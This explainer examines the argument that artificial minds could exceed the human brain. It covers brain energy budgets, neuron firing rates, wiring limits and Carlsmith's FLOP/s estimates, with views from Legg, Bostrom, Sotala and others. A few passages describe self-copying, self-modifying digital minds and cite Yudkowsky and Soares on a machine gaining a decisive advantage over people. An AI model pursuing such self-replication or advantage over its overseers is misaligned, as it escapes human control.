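# Energy and hardware limits of the human brain, and whether artificial minds could exceed them

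## The argument from brain limits to machine superiority

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest data centre for artificial intelligence, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, draws roughly fifty million times as much. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the site at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026; San Diego averages about 800. A number of computer scientists and philosophers conclude from this gap, and from the many mistakes psychologists have found in human reasoning, that artificial minds could think far better than people do. The argument goes back to the 1970s, and its proponents emphasise different parts of it.

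Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, made the physical half of the case on the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Legg described the brain as a "mobile processor" that weighs a few pounds. Its cells signal at 100 or perhaps 200 pulses a second, and the signals travel at about 30 metres a second. A data centre could draw 200 megawatts, weigh several million pounds, run its channels at ten billion cycles a second and send signals at the speed of light. It would exceed the brain by six to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in power, weight, signalling rate and signal speed. Legg answered "absolutely not" when asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible.

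Legg's four figures all describe resources rather than thinking, so drawing a conclusion about intelligence from them requires further premises. Most of the disagreement is about those premises.

### Neurons, watts and FLOP/s

The human brain computes with somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another by firing spikes. A spike is a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Experience changes the strength of synapses, which store much of what a person learns.

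Watts measure power, the rate at which something uses energy. The total energy used is measured in joules (one joule is one watt for one second) or watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours a day, while a site drawing a constant 1,037 megawatts uses about 25 billion watt-hours a day.

Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as multiplications, that a machine does each second. Neurons do not do this kind of arithmetic, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain is an estimate of how much computing a machine would need to do the same job. Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

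Data centres both train and run AI models, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes. Training forms a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Operators can run many copies of a model at once, called instances, so a gigawatt seldom powers a single mind the way 20 watts powers one person's brain.

Efficiency is useful output per unit of a resource, such as operations per joule. Capability is what a system can do, regardless of the resources it uses. The argument concerns capability, so a machine that outthinks a person counts as superior even if it needs a power station to do so.

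### The argument in five steps

1. Biology holds brains to tight budgets of energy, size and speed. A brain has to live on what its owner eats, fit inside a head that can pass through the birth canal, and work with cells that fire a couple of hundred times a second at most.
2. Machines escape those budgets. Engineers can add chips, buildings and power lines, and electronic signals travel millions of times faster than nerve signals.
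3. More or faster computation yields more intelligence.
4. Many human errors are design faults that engineers could remove. The errors in question are mostly cognitive biases, systematic departures of judgement from a stated standard such as logic or probability theory.
5. So artificial minds could exceed human ones.

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) uses Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a machine can be intelligent without thinking the way people do.

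Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion by appealing to hardware. Premise 4 supports it separately, without assuming any extra power, because a machine with the same amount of computation as a brain but no overconfidence would judge some things better than a person does. Someone who doubts that adding chips achieves much can therefore still accept the conclusion from premise 4, and someone who thinks human biases are mostly harmless can accept it from premises 1 to 3.

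The same view of evolution supports both routes. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, argues that evolution optimises well but cannot plan ahead, and that humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked, so nobody should expect them to be close to the best possible design.

### Who made the case

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in 1978. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a factor of one million short of the power of intelligent nervous systems and argued that electronics could close the gap in ten years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he estimated the computing power needed to match the human retina, scaled it up to the size of the brain, and got 100 trillion instructions per second. A companion paper, *When will computer hardware match the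 human brain?* (1998), forecast that cheap machines would reach the necessary power in the 2020s. Moravec thought computing power set the pace of AI, which is a strong form of premise 3. Others disagreed from the start. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, and thought that existing computers were sufficient but theory was lacking.

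Kaj Sotala widened the case beyond hardware. He considered "digital minds", which include both AI built from scratch and uploads, hypothetical human minds transferred into software. He sorted their possible advantages into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from the handicaps of human thinking. Some of the gains look small but add up. For example, a mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year.

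More radically, a digital mind could improve itself by making thousands or even millions of copies, altering each in a different way, testing them all over a long period and deleting any that did not improve. It could also adopt better algorithms, which can matter more than faster hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. Copying would also help digital minds co-operate. A human worker takes two or three decades to raise and educate, whereas a digital mind can multiply as fast as someone can supply hardware, and copies with a common goal have no reason to free-ride on one another.

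The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the list its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. It has ten entries, five for hardware and five for software. On the hardware side, neurons peak at about 200 spikes a second, while a microprocessor runs at two billion cycles a second. Because neurons are so slow, anything a brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, which limits a brain's size. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, they can be no more than 60 centimetres apart, and the whole brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. Under the same condition, a system that signals at the speed of light could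 be as large as a dwarf planet. Computers can also have more processing elements than would fit in a skull, hold more in working memory than the four or five items a person manages, and run on parts that don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades.

Bostrom's software entries overlap heavily with Sotala's. Engineers can edit a program far more easily than a brain, and they can copy it. The copies can share a goal, and a billion of them could synchronise their memories every hour, so that each knew what any of them had learned. The last entry is new mental modules. Seeing feels effortless because people have dedicated neural machinery for it, but they have to do engineering and programming with what Bostrom calls "clunky general-purpose cognition". A machine with modules built for engineering and programming might do both as easily as people see.

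Bostrom acknowledges that sharing memories requires a common format, which the first emulated brains would lack, and that in 2014 the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of computers. His list of ten has no entry for reasoning errors, which are a whole category for Sotala, so Bostrom's version of the case rests much more on premises 1 to 3 than on premise 4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares push premise 2 the furthest. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that machines could get near the limits of physics wherever brains fall short of them. They write that the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep or eat, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. Their speed figure allows a thousand transistor operations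 for each spike. They add that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent. They also don't think a machine must reproduce everything distinctive about human thought. Another supplement, *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, gives the example of Deep Blue, which found winning chess moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov.

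### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three senses in which an artificial mind could "exceed" a human one, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", in the wording of EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things other animals cannot.

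The reading-group guide illustrates the differences with an ordinary task, finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Collective intelligence helps when a task can be split into parts and the benefit outweighs the overhead of communication between them.

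Legg's four figures are not equally relevant to Bostrom's three meanings. Switching rates and signal speeds matter most for speed. Megawatts and floor space matter for numbers, since more hardware can run more instances. AISafety.info points out that the computing power used to train a model can also run many instances of it. Quality does not follow from either. To argue for superior quality, a proponent needs premise 4, a strong reading of premise 3, or something like Bostrom's new modules.

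Bostrom replies that the three kinds of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do for itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually create the others. For example, a fast enough ordinary mind would have time to design a better one. This argument works only if ordinary minds can design a better mind, given enough time.

### Possible, achievable and soon

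The "could" in step 5 is also ambiguous. On the weakest reading, it means only that no law of physics rules out machine superiority. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly for possibility in this sense, as does *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and says that even this is not the physical limit of training efficiency, partly because people could learn from much better data than they do.

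A stronger claim is that engineers could achieve machine superiority with known technology. Gigawatt data centres exist and copying a model is routine, but the software is less certain. Sotala calls it "an open question" how far digital minds could realise their advantages, because nearly all the advantages outside hardware and copying depend on minds being easy enough to modify. Legg said in December 2025 that fixing some of the remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty learning new skills over a long period, required changes in algorithms and architecture as well as more data. Legg also left open whether computational complexity would keep even a superintelligence from doing much better than people on some tasks.

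The physical figures do little to support the separate claim that machines will surpass the brain soon. The brain's power use was the same 20 watts in 1978, when Moravec thought human equivalence might arrive in the following decade. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Sotala reports an informal survey at a 2011 conference in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. In late 2025, Legg guessed that "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can, was about two years away. Such an agent would match an ordinary person, but machines had already surpassed everyone at some individual abilities. Legg's example was that they speak some 150 languages.

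### The main objection to each premise

The budgets in premise 1 are real, but they may not be what limits intelligence, since sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours. Against premise 2, machines have energy budgets too, and *Brain Efficiency*, a long online essay, estimates that the brain's internal signalling is already within about one order of magnitude of the physical limit on energy efficiency. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) disputes premise 3 because he sees little connection between how fast a program runs and how intelligent it is. On premise 4, Sotala accepts that some biases may be the best a brain can do with limited computation. If so, removing them would take more computation as well as better design.

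## How energy, size and wiring limit the human brain

One way to test whether the tight budgets in premise 1 hold thinking back is to ask whether a brain would be bigger, faster or better connected without a given limit. Physiologists have measured the energy limit most closely.

### Where the 20 watts come from

The familiar estimate of the brain's power, 20 watts, is calculated indirectly by multiplying the power of the whole body by the brain's share of it. *Power of a Human Brain*, an informal collection of estimates, converts a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day to 116 watts and attributes about 20% of that to the brain, or 23 watts. Rounding the body's power down to 100 watts gives 20 watts for the brain. Since the brain makes up only about 2% of body weight, it uses about ten times as much energy per gram as the body does on average.

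Taking 20% of 2,400 kilocalories a day slightly overestimates the brain's energy use, because the 20% is its share of what the body uses at rest, while the 2,400 kilocalories also include physical activity. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 17 watts for the brain, which is a fifth of the 85 or so that a man uses lying still.

Some estimates are lower. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, found a figure of 10 watts in a press release about the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen and grouped it with other "brain lore". Figures of 10 or 12 watts may refer to the energy in adenosine triphosphate (ATP) rather than in glucose, the brain's fuel. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, a small molecule that supplies the energy they spend. One molecule of glucose yields about 31 of ATP, which hold a little over half its energy, and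 the rest becomes heat. Twenty watts from glucose therefore become about 11 watts in ATP.

### What the energy pays for

Neurons use most of that ATP to pump sodium and potassium ions across their membranes. A neuron keeps its inside about 70 millivolts below its surroundings by holding sodium ions out and potassium ions in. Each cycle of a protein pump in the membrane pushes three sodium ions out, pulls two potassium ions in and consumes one molecule of ATP. Every signal lets some sodium back in, so dividing the number of sodium ions that enter by three gives the number of ATP molecules needed to pump them out again.

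Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how much energy signaling uses in rodents. Grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses, while white matter consists mainly of long-distance axons. An average spike in a rodent's cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs along about 4 centimetres of branching axon. Charging the neuron's membrane takes at least 288 million sodium ions. They multiplied this by four, because measurements on squid had suggested that sodium and potassium currents overlap and partly cancel. The neuron uses one ATP molecule to pump out three sodium ions, so they divided by three to get 384 million ATP molecules per spike.

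The spike then reaches some 8,000 synapses. At perhaps a quarter of them it releases a packet of glutamate, the chemical that carries most signals from one neuron to the next. Each packet requires about 164,000 ATP molecules, mainly to pump out the ions it lets into the receiving cell, so synaptic transmission adds another 328 million per spike. Even a silent neuron leaks ions, so holding its resting voltage takes 342 million ATP molecules a second, and its supporting cells need another 102 million.

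At four spikes a second, the top of the range reported for rats, the total is 3.3 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second, or 30 micromoles per gram of tissue per minute. Upkeep that has little to do with signalling, such as replacing proteins and moving materials along axons, adds roughly 10, bringing the total to about 40. The measured figure for rats is between 33 and 50, so the estimate does not seem to leave out any large use of energy. The agreement may be partly luck, since published values for the current at a single synapse varied more than tenfold.

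Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, corrected one entry by replacing the squid's factor of four with 1.24, a value from mammalian cortex. This greatly lowered the estimated energy use of spikes and made synapses the largest item in the budget.

| Use of energy in the cortex | Attwell and Laughlin, share of signalling | Howarth and colleagues, share of signalling | Howarth and colleagues, share of total |
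|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 16% |
| Synaptic transmission | 40% | 59% | 44% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 15% |
| Upkeep | – | – | 25% |

The estimate for upkeep is the least certain in the table. In older whole-brain measurements, upkeep accounts for up to half of all energy use, partly because white matter does so little signalling for its size. Jamadar and colleagues put signalling at only 18% of white matter's energy use.

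Human brains probably spend an even larger share of their energy at synapses, because each human neuron has several times as many synapses as a rodent's. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that with ten times as many synapses per neuron, the currents in receiving cells would rise from 34% of the signalling budget to about 74%. In *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski divided the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses and got 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. The rodent audit implies a similar figure, with each synapse releasing about one packet per second and using 164,000 ATP molecules per packet.

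### Communication and computation

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert tried to separate the energy the human cortex uses for computation from the energy it uses to communicate the results, a split that a list of ion flows doesn't show. They found that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation, about 3.5 watts compared with 0.1.

*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on Levy and Calvert's paper, distinguishes communication from computation. Communication carries information from one place to another without transforming it, as the optic nerve carries signals from the eye. Computation turns an input into a different output. On Levy and Calvert's view, each neuron estimates or predicts something hidden in its input and encodes the answer in the intervals between its spikes. A cell in the visual cortex that signals a horizontal bar is computing in this sense.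 Levy and Calvert therefore counted as computation the energy used to pump out the ions that excitatory inputs let in between spikes. They assigned to communication the energy used for the spikes, the resting voltage of the axons and the recycling of transmitter packets. They listed the growth and alteration of synapses separately, at 27% of the cortex's power, which Balasubramanian interprets as the energy needed to keep learning.

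The ratio of 35 is uncertain. A year earlier, in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) had estimated computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. The ratio also depends on how much of the current in receiving cells counts as computation. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of all signalling energy to these currents, so counting all of it as computation would mean that computation and communication use about equal amounts of energy. Either way, moving signals around takes a large part of the brain's energy.

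Communication also uses a lot of energy in computers. Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip may take about 20 femtojoules, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, while fetching them from memory takes around 64,000 times as much. Premise 2 therefore can't be based on the idea that this problem is peculiar to living tissue.

### Hard thinking costs about a watt

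Concentrating on a difficult task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. Jamadar and colleagues base this figure on positron emission tomography, which tracks a radioactive form of glucose that gets trapped in the cells that absorb it, and functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The neurologist Marcus Raichle says in *The restless brain* that the increase is often less than 5%, and credits the observation to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues, who made it more than half a century ago.

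A five per cent increase in the brain's 20-watt power use is one watt, so an hour of hard thought burns less than one extra kilocalorie. Glucose use rises only in the regions that a task engages, and it falls in the network that is most active during daydreaming. Energy use changes most when a person starts a task, and making the task harder adds little.

The brain also puts the other 95% to use. According to the audits above, at least half of the brain's energy goes on signalling, most of which continues whether or not the person is solving a problem. Some of this signalling consolidates memories and some regulates the body. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault suggests in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) that most of the baseline goes on predicting what the body will need next, though this is speculation. Some modelling evidence also suggests that a less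 active baseline would make the brain slower to respond when a task arrives.

So a lack of fuel doesn't stop people from thinking harder in the short term. Zahid Padamsey, another neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that people tire after mental work because they descend from animals that had to conserve energy, not because they have run out of calories. If energy limits human thought, the limit comes from the energy the body must supply to the brain day and night.

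### Why neurons fire so slowly

The clearest sign of the pressure to save energy is how seldom neurons fire. A neuron can fire at most about 500 times a second and would carry the most information at about 250, but the average is 4. Synapses also release transmitter for only about 20% of the spikes that reach them. These low rates make sense as a way to get more information from each unit of energy. Padamsey's review of the evidence, as described in Quanta Magazine, found that neurons carry the most bits per ATP molecule when they fire fewer than 10 times a second.

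Howarth and colleagues' figures imply that spikes and synaptic transmission use 60% of the energy in grey matter at 4 spikes a second. The faster brain, firing at 250 spikes a second, would use more than 60 times as much energy on these processes and about 38 times as much overall. A 20-watt brain would then need some 750 watts, several times what the rest of the body uses. This estimate applies rodent figures to a whole human brain and assumes that each spike triggers transmitter release as often as before, but no plausible correction would reduce the demand to a level the body could supply.

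Energy also affects how neurons represent information. In an example from Attwell and Laughlin, a brain has to distinguish 100 conditions, only one of which holds at a time. It could assign one neuron to each condition, which takes 100 neurons with one active. It could also represent each condition with a pair of active neurons, which takes only 15 neurons because 15 neurons form 105 different pairs. If every neuron uses one unit of energy to maintain its resting voltage and an active neuron uses one more, the first scheme uses 101 units and the second 17. At higher firing rates, active neurons use more energy and the saving shrinks, to about fourfold at 4 spikes a second. For neurons firing at that rate, the most energy-efficient arrangement has about 15% of them active at once.

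These arguments start from the brain as it is and look for a quantity it optimizes, which is easier than predicting the brain in advance. Jamadar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work on energy and evolution still rests on models. For firing rates, though, the gap between 4 and 250 is so wide, and closing it would take so much energy, that energy clearly limits them.

### The price of more neurons

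A brain could also gain processing power by adding neurons, but its total energy use rises almost in proportion to their number. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared glucose use with neuron counts in six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%, although she had reason to expect that larger brains would have larger neurons that each used more energy.

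The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on 20 watts, so each extra billion neurons would use about a quarter of a watt, or 5 kilocalories a day. Doubling the number would take roughly 400 kilocalories a day, about as much as a large sandwich provides. That is little for people with plenty of food, but it can be a severe constraint on an animal that forages. Herculano-Houzel points out in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that great apes spend up to eight hours a day finding food to run their large bodies and brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons. In her view, humans escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the calories in food available, and our ancestors' brains began to grow at about the time they started to use fire, some 1.5 million years ago. This explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on the two dates coinciding.

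Studies of living children provide more direct evidence. Jamadar and colleagues note that the brain uses up to half of a child's basal energy at the peak of early development. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimate a higher peak, at about two thirds of resting energy use and over 40% of daily energy use. They also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains use the most glucose, and that growth speeds up again as the brain's demand falls. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the brain and body were competing for the same energy.

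Brain volume gives a slightly different rule for energy use than neuron number does. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (Karbowski, 2007) found that across mammals the brain's energy use rises with its volume to the power 0.86, so doubling the volume raises energy use by about 80%. The two rules mostly agree, because in many mammals a larger brain has fewer neurons per gram, but they differ at extremes. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent with 86 billion neurons would have a 45-kilogram brain, too heavy for the animal to carry. Her fixed energy use per neuron implies that this brain would run on about 20 watts, while Karbowski's exponent implies closer to 400. Primates pack their neurons much more tightly, which is how a human head holds so many.

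### Longer wires, thicker axons and noise

Extra neurons are of little use unless signals can reach them. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains get larger, so they lie further apart and signals take longer to travel between them. A thicker axon carries spikes faster, but Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40%. Speed therefore increases with about the square root of width, so an axon must be four times as wide to double its speed, which takes four times the energy and sixteen times the volume. Myelin, the fatty insulation around many long axons, increases speed more efficiently, and brains already use a great deal of it.

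The corpus callosum is the thick bundle of axons that joins the brain's two halves. If it grew enough to keep the halves of a large brain as well connected as those of a small one, with axons thick enough to prevent extra delay, it would push the halves apart and cancel the benefit.

As brains get larger across species, white matter takes up a growing share of their volume, yet connectivity still falls and signal delays still lengthen. The cortex also divides into more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each and few long links between them. In humans, those links contain surprisingly few axons. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (2022) puts the median at about 6,200 between two areas in the same half of the cortex, and 1,300 between areas in opposite halves. An earlier analysis by Karbowski, *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, concludes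 that brains probably have to sacrifice some computational power to save space and energy.

Wiring therefore meets the test at the start of this section, since larger brains visibly lose connections and speed. But there may be no size at which adding neurons stops helping. Simon Laughlin, who worked on the 2001 audit, expects diminishing returns instead.

Smaller parts would let the brain fit more neurons into the same space and send signals over shorter distances, but noise limits how small they can be. Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close to let ions through. These channels are so small that heat alone can open or close them. A neuron gets a reliable signal by averaging over many channels, and a thinner axon has room for fewer. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated in 2005 and 2007 that below a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, one channel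 opening by chance can set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes a second, more than the average neuron's four real ones. Slightly thinner axons would produce over a hundred false spikes a second.

Stiffer channels would flip less often, but a neuron would need more energy to work them. This trade-off limits miniaturisation, and the cortex is close to the limit, but the limit applies only to cells that use the kind of channel that evolved. An engineer using other materials would face a different trade-off between noise and energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski, in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, nevertheless find that cortical and electronic networks follow similar design principles.

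### Heat and the birth canal

Heat looks like a weaker constraint. Nearly all the energy a brain uses becomes heat, and the blood carries most of it away. At a normal flow of about three quarters of a litre a minute, 20 watts warm the blood by less than half a degree Celsius. A brain that used more energy would need more blood to supply oxygen, and the extra flow would also cool it. Even the 750-watt brain would be limited by blood supply before heat, because it would need about 28 litres of blood a minute, more than most hearts can pump.

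The birth canal is the best-known and most disputed limit. In the traditional account, which the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn named the "obstetrical dilemma" in 1960, walking upright required a narrow pelvis while intelligence required a large head, and human babies are born helpless because they have to leave before the head gets too big. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) proposed that the mother's metabolism determines when birth happens instead. A person can sustain only about twice their resting energy use for months, and a pregnant woman nears that limit by the ninth month, while the fetus's needs are still rising. Dunsworth's team calculated that a pelvis about three centimetres wider would have room for a newborn whose brain was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's. Anna Warrener and colleagues (2015) found that people with wider hips used no more energy when walking and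 running, which removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the pelvis had to stay narrow.

The metabolic account is stronger, but it hasn't ruled out the pelvis as a constraint. Human babies do fit tightly and sometimes get stuck, and a wide pelvis might have drawbacks besides the extra energy needed for walking. The dispute has limited bearing on premise 1 because both accounts explain how much the brain grows before birth, when it reaches less than a third of its adult size. Neither sets a limit on how large it can grow afterwards.

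## How much computation it takes to match a brain

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computing a machine would need to do the brain's work. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is more likely than not enough, given the right software. A current AI chip can do that many operations per second. By contrast, Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculate that a superintelligence would draw 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Most of this disagreement is about what a machine has to reproduce to match a brain.

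### Enough for the tasks, or equivalent to the brain

Carlsmith asks whether some number of FLOP/s is enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. A task here means turning certain inputs into certain outputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The machine need not be conscious or work anything like a brain.

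He compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge over the river is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, a builder might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until someone explains what the number is for.

"The FLOP/s equivalent of the brain" is just as unclear. It could mean the least computation that would do the brain's tasks by any method, which is hard to infer from a single example. It could mean the computation needed to do them in a brain-like way, but then someone has to decide how closely the method must resemble the brain's. It could also mean the computation needed by a system that engineers could find through training, which raises many other questions, or it could rest on a loose analogy with the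 ratings of ordinary computers. Carlsmith avoids all four by asking only how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks.

If his estimate is right, a machine with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s could do the tasks, and one with less might too. He assumes that the machine has adequate memory and bandwidth, and he leaves out the computation used in training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, trained on about five million games before it played at full strength.

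### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The model doesn't have to include every molecule, because events inside a cell can affect a person's behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can summarise or omit the rest.

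The calculation starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals a second.

A computer can represent a spike's effect at a synapse by adding one number to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. The addition needn't be precise, because a synapse seems to store only a few bits of information. Complications, such as the way the effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, could raise this to as much as 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. The resulting estimates for the whole brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

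The assumed firing rate is lower than the four spikes a second in the rodent energy audits. It relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 with more generous assumptions. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, which makes measured rates too high. But Lennie's calculation came before the 2012 correction that greatly lowered the estimated energy per spike, so the true rate could well be above one a second. At four spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise to 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, a small change for a range that already covers four orders of magnitude.

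Older estimates often assumed far higher firing rates. Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second used 100 spikes a second, and Carlsmith's firing rates would cut it to between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>. Much of the disagreement among these estimates comes from the firing rates and synapse counts they assume. They use roughly the same method, but this is weak evidence that the method is right.

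A model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or again between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, gives figures within this range for the standard neuron models. The simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming current while some of it leaks away, fires when the voltage reaches a threshold, and then resets. It takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, or at most 40,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model follows the sodium and potassium currents separately and can take more than a thousand FLOP per millisecond, or about a million FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

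The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows exactly how the brain learns. Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slower than spikes. He makes a similar argument about the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and messages from supporting cells called glia. These may well matter to thought, but they tend to be slower, less precisely targeted or less common than spikes, and so take less computation to model.

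There are serious arguments that the range is too low. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates a second, and each update takes one or more operations. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues used a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and scaling their network up to the whole brain could require about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The range could also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one separately may be wasteful. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is sufficient than that it is necessary.

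### Working from function, physics and communication

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computation required to the size of the whole brain. This avoids the question of which cellular details matter. Moravec's estimate, mentioned earlier, starts from the retina. He reckoned that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. But the retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates movement. Neural networks that predict its output more fully need perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and scaling these up gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>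 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumes that the network would need 100 times as much computation to recognise images as well as people do, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. This gives between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the two adjustments "very made-up", and less or more cautious choices give estimates from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI systems with the brain functions they resemble and put the brain's basic capacity below 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain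 performance in FLOPS*.

The limit method estimates an upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ordinary FLOP/s. With today's circuit designs for multiplication, the figure drops to around 10<sup>19</sup>. The true requirement could be higher if the brain computes in ways that erase very few bits, but several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that it is far lower.

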